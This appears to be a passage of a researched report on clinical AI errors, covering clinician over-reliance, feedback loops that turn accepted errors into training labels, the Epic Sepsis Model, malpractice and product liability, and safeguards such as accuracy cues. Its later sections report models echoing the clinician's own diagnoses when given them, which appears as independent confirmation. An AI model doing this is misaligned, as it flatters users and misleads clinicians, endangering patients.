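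When a system remotely identifies a person from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 generally bars users from acting on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article has no such rule for diagnoses, although a wrong diagnosis can do as much harm as a wrong identification.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. According to the law firm CMS, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

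The EU AI Act generally classes an AI medical device as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Its developer will then probably have to satisfy both laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written just after legislators reached the deal, notes that the deal fully exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, but not medical devices. That may change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

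If a developer doesn't offer a general chatbot for medical purposes, the chatbot is not a medical device, so it doesn't become high-risk by this route even if doctors use it for clinical questions. Many clinicians in the Elsevier survey regularly used such tools at work.

### Assumed review and measured review

The effect of an assumed catch rate can be calculated from the first term of the earlier formula, e(1 − c), if e now stands for the share of outputs that are harmful. Suppose a developer expects 7.8% of outputs to be harmful, the share that reviewers found in the Kenyan clinics, and assumes that clinicians will stop 90% of those. Then 0.78% of outputs would be harmful and get through. In Kenya, clinicians at least partly adopted 67 harmful outputs in 1,469 consultations, or 4.6%, which is nearly six times the rate the developer would expect.

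The 90% is an invented assumption, and the Kenyan figure is also imperfect because in some of the 67 cases the clinician had already made the error before seeing the advice. But a product's apparent safety can depend heavily on the share of harmful outputs that clinicians stop, even when nobody has measured it. If clinicians stop only 42%, the developer would have to cut the harmful share from 7.8% to about 1.3% to achieve the same result.

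Overestimating the catch rate distorts the estimate of harm more when the assumed rate is high. A developer who assumes clinicians catch 90% of model errors when they catch 80% underestimates the harm by half. Assuming 42% when the true rate is 32% underestimates it by only about 15%.

Improving the product can widen the gap. Kenyan clinicians may have "stopped" many of the harmful outputs only because they left much of the tool's advice unused, good and bad alike. If a developer redesigns the tool so that clinicians act on more of its advice, they will probably act on more of the harmful advice too, unless they can tell the two apart. A risk analysis that still uses the old rate of stopped outputs would then be wrong, even if that rate was accurate when it was measured.

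### How accepted errors come to count as correct answers

Developers could correct their assumptions with data from real use, but over-reliance distorts that data as well. The distortion can build up in five steps:

1. The model gives a wrong output, and the clinician accepts it.
2. The software logs the acceptance, and the developer counts it as a sign that the output was correct.
3. Nobody reports the error, because nobody has noticed it.
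4. The accepted output becomes part of the patient's record, and the developer or a researcher later uses such records as labels, the answers against which they train or test a model.
5. The next version learns to repeat the error or earns credit for repeating it, and its good results persuade people that it needs less checking.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 780 are wrong. If clinicians correct 42% of the errors and leave all the right answers alone, the log will contain 328 corrections, and the model's error rate will appear to be 3.3% instead of 7.8%. If the clinicians then grow more trusting and correct only 20% of the errors, the apparent error rate will roughly halve to 1.6%, even though the model hasn't improved.

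Accepted errors also distort testing. The 9,672 outputs that clinicians accepted at the start include 452 errors. If the developer uses all 9,672 as the correct answers in a test set, a new model that makes no mistakes will score 95.3%, while one that repeats all of the old model's answers will score 100%.

Some errors come to light when patients come back, nurses ask questions, or biopsies contradict scans. Some developers also have experts label test cases from scratch. The loop is strongest where the outcome never becomes clear or the label is a matter of judgment. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of bone marrow samples. A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, requires at least 10% of the cells to be abnormal plasma cells, and experts disagree about which cells count. When researchers settle such disagreements by majority vote, the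 label no longer shows that the case was borderline. A model that scores 94% against these labels agrees with a particular group of experts 94% of the time, which is a weaker claim than being right that often.

### An experiment with two sets of labels

Direct evidence covers only parts of this loop. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the measured benefit of an AI depends on the labels used to score it. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis (joint wear) in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this once with AI and once without, in random order, 28 days apart. In the AI session, they gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

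The AI was trained on a public collection of X-rays, and the researchers first scored the students against that collection's labels. They chose 50 images so that the AI was right on 35. A radiologist and two radiologists in training then regraded the images without seeing the original labels or the AI's answers. They graded 23 as intermediate, meaning neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased, and the main analysis excluded those images.

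| Scored against | Images | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08 to 1.40) |
| New expert panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |

The AI seemed to give a clear benefit when measured against the original labels, but against the panel's grades the benefit was smaller and could be due to chance. Most of the original gain had come from images that the panel could not classify. On those images, seeing the AI's answer moved students towards the original label 116 times and away from it 26 times. The students were picking up the labelling conventions of the AI's training data in the cases where those conventions were most open to dispute.

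Leaving out the doubtful images explains much of the difference. On the 27 clear images, the original labels also showed a small benefit that could be due to chance. But the benefit also disappeared when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones as healthy (odds ratio 1.02), and it remained uncertain when they counted them as diseased (1.11).

The measured rate of over-reliance also changed, with students following a wrong answer from the AI in 15.6% of their readings according to the original labels but 7.8% according to the panel. About half of that fall came from excluding the doubtful images, and half came from the panel changing the labels on five others from healthy to diseased. The AI had also classified three of those five as diseased, so 101 readings that had counted as over-reliance became justified agreement. It had classified the other two as healthy, so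 51 readings that had counted as justified agreement became over-reliance. Step 5 of the loop would conceal those 51 errors because the original labels contained the same mistake as the AI's answers.

The study doesn't demonstrate the whole loop, because the original labels did not come from people who had used the AI. Baltay and colleagues also found no sign that the AI shared a particular bias with those labels. The AI matched the original label less often on images where the panel disagreed with it (17 of 28) than on the others (18 of 22). The panel isn't necessarily closer to the truth, as its members' agreement on the exact grade was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Teenagers without medical training may also respond to an AI very differently from clinicians. The study does establish that, for the same readings, the AI's benefit can look clear or uncertain, and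 the measured over-reliance can double or halve, depending on who supplied the reference answers.

### The sepsis model whose failures stayed out of sight

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a tool whose poor performance clinicians could not detect at the bedside. Epic, which makes electronic health records, offered hospitals the model to score inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert staff when the score was high. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, in which people outside the company tested the model on patients at their own hospital.

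The model's area under the curve (AUC), which Sánchez also cites, was 0.63. Given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), yet it raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays.

Clinicians who had been working with the model could not have calculated these figures from their own experience. When the model misses a case, no alert appears, so a doctor who recognises the sepsis anyway has no reason to look up the model's score, and a doctor who also misses it doesn't know there is anything to look up. A doctor may also see too few cases to judge the model. With a sensitivity of 33%, a doctor who treats five patients with sepsis has about a one in five chance of seeing alerts for at least three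 of them, and might conclude that the model works well. False alarms are easier to see, but they mostly teach staff to ignore alerts. Only someone who lists every patient with sepsis, with or without an alert, can find out how many the model missed.

The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data, so the 2021 figures do not describe the current version. FDA now lists sepsis alarm software as an example of a regulated device because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports urgent decisions. Regulators can require evidence before sale, but a model that did well in its developer's tests may still do badly in a particular hospital, as happened in Michigan.

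### What the developer cannot see

Developers have good reasons for leaving the last check to clinicians. A developer can't examine the patient, and the model has only what somebody has typed, scanned or recorded. The LLM in the Nairobi clinics didn't allow for the altitude, and AMIE didn't have the dates of two heart tests, but clinicians could supply both facts. To prevent every such error, a developer would need each clinic's drug stock, local abbreviations and referral options, along with the patient's own account.

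A developer could also make a tool refuse to answer whenever it might lack context, but the tool would then refuse most of the time. The Spanish family doctors made better diagnoses with an assistant that was wrong in roughly a third of consultations. Patients would have lost that benefit if the assistant's developer had waited for a model that needed no checking.

These arguments are sound for errors that conflict with something the clinician knows or can look up. They are much weaker for other errors:

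| Error | What the clinician sees | Who is better placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice conflicts with the patient's allergies, treatment or circumstances | The conflict, if they know the fact or look it up | The clinician |
| A summary leaves out a finding | A text that reads as complete | The developer, by comparing summaries with their sources |
| Risk scores are too low across a whole hospital | One patient's score at a time | The hospital, from the outcomes of many patients |
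| The diagnosis is wrong in a way that most clinicians would also get wrong | A plausible answer | The developer, by testing on cases with a later confirmed diagnosis |

A risk analysis could give each kind of error its own catch rate, with a rate near zero where the clinician has nothing to compare the output with. For those errors, the developer would have to rely on a better model or on monitoring that doesn't depend on clinicians' complaints. The hospital and the developer would have to cooperate on this monitoring, because the hospital has the patients' outcomes and the developer knows which version of the model produced each output.

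## Who is held responsible when a model error gets through

When a clinician misses a model's error and a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who pays. In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman with severe kidney disease goes to hospital with a blood clot in her leg. A language model in the hospital's records system drafts a prescription for enoxaparin, a drug that stops clots from growing, at the usual dose of 1 mg per kilogram twice a day. Her kidneys clear the drug slowly, so she should get that dose only once a day. The physician signs the draft. Four days later, a brain bleed leaves her permanently disabled.

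Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* explains that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient harmed by a model error can't sue the model. She could sue the physician, the hospital or the developer, and would have to prove something different against each.

### The claim against the physician

The claim against the physician would be for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In the United States or Germany, a patient must prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured her (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). English law requires the same. A physician who treats a patient owes her a duty, so the dispute would be about breach and causation.

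A physician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a US surgical society, defines that standard as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. English courts use the *Bolam* test of 1957, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the field would have accepted what the doctor did. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, judges can reject that body's view if it doesn't withstand logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published a statement on liability for harm from AI. *Bolam* still applies, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

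The patient would probably prove that the physician breached the duty of care. Her kidney results were in the record, the lower dose is in the drug's prescribing information, and comparing the two takes seconds. The tool's failure would not excuse the physician. Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* that the organisations that defend British doctors regard AI as "just another tool".

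The physician might reply that busy colleagues also sign drafts without reopening the chart. Under *Bolam*, that common practice supports the defence, but a judge could find it illogical when the draft involves a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The physician would have a stronger defence if the model missed a diagnosis that most competent physicians would also have missed. Signing that draft would probably not be negligent, so a patient harmed by the error may have no claim against the physician.

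Causation is harder to prove. Suppose that 2% of similar patients have a serious bleed on the right dose and 3% on the doubled one. Of every three patients who bleed on the doubled dose, two would have bled anyway, so on these figures, the overdose probably didn't cause a particular patient's bleed. If she must prove that it more likely than not did, she would need evidence about herself, such as a blood test that showed far too much of the drug. Some courts relax this requirement in certain kinds of cases.

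### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A physician can also be blamed for overriding the model. Suppose the model had correctly drafted the once-daily dose and the physician, thinking this was a mistake, had changed it to twice a day. The log would then show that the hospital's own software had been right.

According to Sánchez's summary of an analysis by the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, clinicians are not yet negligent if they don't use AI, because its use is not yet customary, but those who do use it may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or disregarding a right one. The standard may change as tools improve. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that unreasonable failure to use a validated tool could attract criticism once guidelines include it, while adopting a poorly validated one too early could itself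 be negligent.

Rejecting an AI tool's advice can place a greater burden on a clinician than following it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, although an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it requires the clinician to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and to bear the consequences if the tool was right. A clinician who mainly wants to avoid blame would have a reason to accept the flag.

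### How lay people judge a physician who disagrees with an AI

In the United States, lay juries commonly decide whether a physician was negligent. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a malpractice case. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

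In the case, a physician treats a woman for ovarian cancer after consulting the hospital's AI system. The AI recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician accepts or rejects the recommendation. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision. The table groups the mean ratings by the dose the patient received.

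| Dose given | AI's recommendation | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the physicians' highest rating, but its confidence intervals fit 6.07.)

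Among the US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The AI's agreement therefore affected the rating at least as much as following normal practice did. When the dose was nonstandard, the AI's agreement raised German physicians' ratings by 0.76 points but German lay people's by only 0.07.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of malpractice claims need not stop physicians from following AI advice. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, all three groups judged it about as reasonable to accept the advice as to reject it. Lawyers had expected that following such advice would increase physicians' legal risk.

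The experiment is only a rough guide to verdicts. Every average was above the midpoint of 4, so a difference of half a point might not change who wins. Participants heard no competing experts and did not deliberate, and the researchers excluded more than 40% of the lay participants, mainly for not finishing or for failing attention checks. Jurors may also be less forgiving of a clear mistake, such as a doubled dose of enoxaparin in kidney failure, than of a nonstandard dose that someone can defend as a choice.

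In another experiment (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who was sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

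| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of participants who blamed the radiologist was 13 to 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right than when no AI was used. If the AI made the same error as the radiologist, the share was only slightly lower than with no AI, if at all. But when participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the cancer case, the same information made a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

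Jurors in such a case know that the alert was correct, but the radiologist had to judge it among many false ones. Jurors can learn what the radiologist faced from the tool's false alarm rate, so a hospital that never measures that rate deprives its radiologists of a defence. The experiment did not include a radiologist who followed a false alarm and caused an unnecessary operation, so it can't show whether jurors punish radiologists as readily for following the AI as for disagreeing with it.

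### The claim against the hospital

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so the patient could sue the hospital for the physician's mistake. This claim fails if the claim against the physician fails, and in the United States it may also fail if the physician was an independent contractor.

In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, considers claims far more likely against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against an AI developer. According to Clyde & Co, NHS trusts that use AI also have a non-delegable duty of care, so they can't escape it by handing the task to somebody else. NHS Resolution's cover includes tools that staff use without approval, as long as they use them to treat NHS patients in the course of their employment. It does not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

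The patient could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it never tested whether kidney results reached the model, or because it gave physicians more drafts than they could check. She would have to prove that a competent hospital would have done better and that this would have prevented the overdose.

She might have trouble getting the evidence. She would need to know which version of the model wrote the draft, what data it received and what the physician saw on the screen. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record the version in use, how staff considered its outputs, and why they followed or overrode a recommendation. A hospital can use such records to defend itself, but they can also show that it ignored a known fault.

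Hospitals have more to do themselves when a tool is not regulated as a medical device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* cites guidance from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, under which some AI scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA tells users of these products to consider what they need for safe deployment.

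### The claim against the developer

The patient could sue the developer for negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, she would have to show that the developer had designed or tested the model carelessly, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own files. Under strict product liability, she would have to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

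Product liability law may not cover software. In New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warns that UK law does not clearly define AI systems as products. Clinicians could then bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system. In 2020 a US federal appeals court held that an algorithm for scoring criminal defendants was not a product under New Jersey law, though other US courts have allowed product liability claims over software.

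If the claim gets past this point, the patient must show that the wrong draft was a defect. The developer would probably answer that every model makes some errors, that this one makes fewer than physicians do, and that the intended use included a physician's review. The patient's best reply would be to point to a safer design, such as a fixed rule that compares every enoxaparin dose with the latest kidney result.

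The patient might also claim that the developer failed to warn her. In most US states, the learned-intermediary doctrine would defeat this claim if the developer had adequately warned the physician. The doctrine requires a manufacturer to warn the prescriber rather than the patient, because the manufacturer can't advise each patient and the prescriber can weigh the risks for each one. Courts developed it for prescription drugs and later applied it to medical devices.

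If courts apply this doctrine to clinical AI, a notice that the model may overlook test results could fulfill the developer's duty to warn. Even a poor warning may not make the developer liable, because the patient must usually prove that a better warning would have changed what the physician did. If the physician testifies that they already knew language models make mistakes, that would undermine the patient's case. Training clinicians about AI errors could therefore protect developers from liability, even though trained physicians still miss many errors.

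The doctrine concerns warnings, so it does not defeat a claim that the design was unsafe. It also makes less sense if the physician can't see what the warning is about. A physician can follow a drug label's instruction to halve the dose in kidney failure, but can't learn from a general notice that "outputs may be wrong" which output to doubt.

### What contracts change

A contract between the hospital and the developer does not bind the patient, but it can determine who ultimately pays the damages. For example, a patient might win £2 million from the hospital when the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or £100,000. The hospital would then pay at least 95% of the damages, even if the model's error caused all the harm.

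NHS Resolution advises hospitals to require enough indemnity cover from the manufacturer and to agree on how they will recover money after a claim. Hospitals that accept the risk themselves may take on additional liability. Large hospital groups may be able to negotiate indemnity terms, but small practices will often have to accept the terms the vendor offers.

### The European Union's new product rules

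The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, which resolves the dispute there over whether it is one. The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a tool already in use stays under the older rules at least until the developer substantially modifies it.

Several of the new rules would help the patient. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity still makes it excessively difficult for her to prove a defect or a causal link, the court must presume it if she has shown it to be likely. A contract can't exclude the developer's liability to her.

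The developer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to a third party's mistake, such as the physician's failure to check. It can only try to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. Courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. After decades of research on automation bias, a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee busy physicians signing drafts unread.

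The Directive leaves a gap for tools that give advice. Under its preamble, software is a product but information is not. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The article had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a woman who followed the advice had sued. The developer of a chatbot might argue that a wrong dose is also only wrong information. That argument seems weaker for a tool that calculates doses from a patient's record, because the software's purpose is to produce the right dose.

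The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes its purpose as making information and evidence easier to obtain in malpractice cases involving AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. If the hospital caused the overdose by setting up the tool badly, the patient must therefore rely on national negligence law, without the presumptions that help her against the developer.

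### The first claims and complaints

According to Sánchez, the barrister and ethicist Daniel Sokol wrote in the *BMJ* in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, had received its first claims in which AI use may have contributed to the harm. He also reported that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, had received referrals about misuse of AI. Sokol advises doctors who accept or reject AI advice to record a reason other than the fact that the system produced it.

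HSJ (2026), a health service magazine, obtained figures on how often clinicians were reported to their regulators over AI use. The GMC received eight complaints in 2025, each about a different doctor, and six more about five doctors in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage and investigated two, one of which was still open in July. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026.

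These numbers are small for regulators that receive thousands of complaints a year, and they may miss many cases. A patient who receives a wrong dose may never learn that a model suggested it. Claims can also arrive years later, since patients in England generally have three years to start one. NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI, so the outcome of the invented case is a prediction based on older principles.

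### Rules that require the clinician to review

Professional bodies mostly hold the clinician responsible. HSJ reports that the GMC holds doctors "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". The US Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

Some US states require review by law. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use. Illinois requires a licensed professional to approve therapy treatment plans that AI drafts. In California, a licensed clinician must make the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* calls the US rules a patchwork and notes considerable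 uncertainty about how courts and licensing boards will apply them.

These laws can make it easier to sue a physician who signed without reading, because in many states breaking a safety law is evidence of negligence or even proves breach of duty.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to this way of assigning blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, even though that person may have had little control over what happened. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who suddenly had to take over when automation failed.

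The physician in the invented case fits this description fairly well. They did not choose the model, could not see which test results it had used, and did not decide how many drafts to review per hour, but theirs is the only name on the prescription. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't count on it as a failsafe. The experiments with planted errors support the claim that review is unreliable.

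A clinician can be blamed for an error without having to pay the damages. In the NHS, the employer's scheme pays them, and the GMC investigated only two of the eight complaints from 2025. So far, these figures don't show British doctors taking much of the blame for AI. But an investigation can be distressing even if it ends without sanctions, and physicians who carry their own malpractice insurance are more exposed.

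Elish's argument also concerns incentives. If the physician or hospital pays for every error that a physician could in theory have caught, the developer saves nothing on liability claims by preventing those errors.

### The case for keeping clinicians responsible

A duty to check AI advice gives physicians a reason to use facts about the patient that the developer can't see. If following the advice were a complete defence, a physician who noticed a doubtful dose would be legally safer approving it than questioning it.

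Physicians already answer for decisions based on devices whose inner workings they don't fully understand. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* compares competence with AI to the competence needed for ultrasound or fetal monitoring. In the paper's account, an AI recommendation is evidence that the clinician must interpret, and institutions should share responsibility for training and technical support.

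Many doctors seem to accept some responsibility. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents held the clinician solely responsible when something goes wrong with AI, and 48% held the clinician jointly responsible with the hospital, the developer or both. Nobody held the developer solely responsible. The survey was small, and a general question doesn't show what these doctors would consider fair in a particular case.

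These arguments justify a duty to check what a competent clinician can check in the time available, but not blaming a physician for missing an omission that nothing on the screen or in the chart revealed. Fear of liability can't help anyone notice such an omission.

### Sharing liability by who could have prevented the error

Several proposals would assign liability to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. In the invented case, that depends on why the draft was wrong:

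| Cause of the wrong dose | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The hospital's laboratory system never sent the kidney result | The hospital, by testing the connection |
| The model received the result but ignored it | The developer, by adding a fixed dose check |
| The draft carried a clear kidney warning, which the physician dismissed | The physician, unless most drafts carry similar warnings |

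Suppose the model ignored the result, and 20 hospitals each use the model for 100,000 prescriptions a year. If physicians spent an extra 30 seconds checking each prescription, they would together need about 16,700 hours a year. The developer could write the dose check once and update it when guidelines change. Making the developer pay for these overdoses encourages it to add the check, which takes less work overall. Physicians would still have to look at each prescription, because they also catch errors that no rule anticipates.

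Medical Protection wants responsibility to lie with those best able to control or mitigate the risks, and product liability law to be updated to reflect this. It defends doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability to developers. The AMA's policy is similar, but adds that an organisation that forces physicians to use an AI system should be liable if the mandate prevents them from reducing the risk.

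The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare puts more emphasis on contracts. Its members agreed at an early meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to the minutes. In its final report in September 2026, the commission recommended a "shared-responsibility model" in which contracts set out the risk controls that manufacturers and health care providers must each maintain, according to HTN. It also wants the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients can obtain redress. Medical Protection welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" but criticised the lack of specific recommendations on product liability law. The government has yet to respond, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

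Contracts can set out in advance, and in detail, who is responsible for what, but the stronger party may shift the risk to the weaker one. Strict product liability protects patients regardless of what the contract says and gives the developer a reason to improve the design. It does less to make a hospital test the model's connections to its own systems or give staff enough time. New Zealand avoids much of the dispute over responsibility by compensating patients for treatment injuries without proof of fault, though a public fund puts less financial pressure on whoever could have prevented the injury.

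The simplest arrangement for the patient would probably be for the hospital to compensate her first and then recover a share from the developer, depending on what caused the error. She would not have to find out whether the model had received her kidney result before being paid. The hospital and developer would need a log of what the model received, what it displayed and what the physician changed, because without one the clearest evidence would be the physician's signature.

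## Which safeguards improve error detection

A safeguard should help clinicians catch a larger share of wrong AI advice without leading them to override much more of the correct advice, so researchers have to test it on both. If every test case contained wrong advice, a warning on every output would look effective, because the test couldn't show how often clinicians rejected correct advice. Liability rules can give developers, hospitals and clinicians a reason to prevent errors, but they don't help a physician identify which outputs are wrong.

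### Accuracy cues

An accuracy cue shows clinicians how likely the advice is to be right, so they can concentrate on checking the doubtful cases. The best test comes from the group that planted errors in GPT-4o's advice in Pakistan. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint posted 2 June 2026) describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

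In a trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, one group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark (a standard set of test cases) and, for each case, a numeric rating with a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry, three models generated confidence ratings for each recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

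Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered a similar score by 14 points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of AI training. The cues may therefore offset about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different models.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the cues lowered scores on the three cases where the advice was right. The average would be the same if the cues left those scores unchanged and raised scores on the other three cases by about 15 points, or if they lowered those scores by 5 points and raised the others by about 20. In a clinic where only 8% of recommendations are wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.2 points, and the second would lower it by 3.0.

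The rating can also mislead physicians if the other models make the same mistake. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85% and two of the three rating models are 95% confident in a wrong diagnosis. The light turns red only if the third model's confidence is below 65%. If all three are 95% confident, the physician sees an orange light and a high number beside a wrong answer, which may be worse than seeing no rating.

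Such failures were probably rarer in the trial than they would be in a clinic. GPT-5.1 wrote the advice and was also one of the three rating models. It had not made the inserted errors, but it might well give its own errors a high rating. Models from different companies also share errors. For example, all five AI systems in the study of invented primary care cases got the same eight diagnoses wrong. A harder test would use the advising model's own errors, including some that the rating models missed, and check whether physicians who saw a high rating did worse on the missed errors than physicians who saw no rating.

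The cues require three extra model calls per case and take little of the physician's time. A bigger drawback may be that physicians stop noticing the warning colours, because any average below 100% produces an orange or red light, and much of the correct advice will therefore carry one too.

### Who should answer first

If clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's, they can't anchor on its answer, and the software can show them where the two diagnoses differ. They also keep practising diagnosis without the model. For these reasons, Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment first in every case.

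Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output doesn't stop clinicians from giving in afterwards. The endoscopists in the bowel study all did this, but they abandoned 36% of their right answers when the AI then gave a wrong one. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents also judged each mammogram before seeing the AI's output. They sometimes changed their category because the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, which is a benefit of AI. At other times they changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves, which can introduce errors.

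When clinicians answer first, their answers can also bias the model if they are included in its input. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own assessment. In the second workflow, clinicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers.

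After the trial, the researchers sampled 58 cases, 29 from each workflow, and compared the model's list of diagnoses with the three that a clinician had written unaided. The model's list included all three in 48% of cases when it was given the clinician's answer, and in 3% when it was given only the case. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Clinicians may mistake the model's repetition of their own ideas for independent confirmation, which is most dangerous when those ideas are wrong.

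Clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored 3.0 points higher overall than those who saw it later, but this difference could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone (1.1 to 16). They also spent 57 seconds less per case, though that could be due to chance too.

These results suggest that clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the model's make less use of good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites similar findings from research on earlier decision support, where suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. The results don't show that seeing the model's answer first is safer, because the model alone scored higher than the clinicians, so deferring to it usually helped,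 and the researchers planted no errors.

### How a clinician's input steers a model

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published hospital cases and running each one 20 times. Each model worked on the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning that included the correct diagnosis, and then with misleading reasoning that left it out and proposed harmful next steps.

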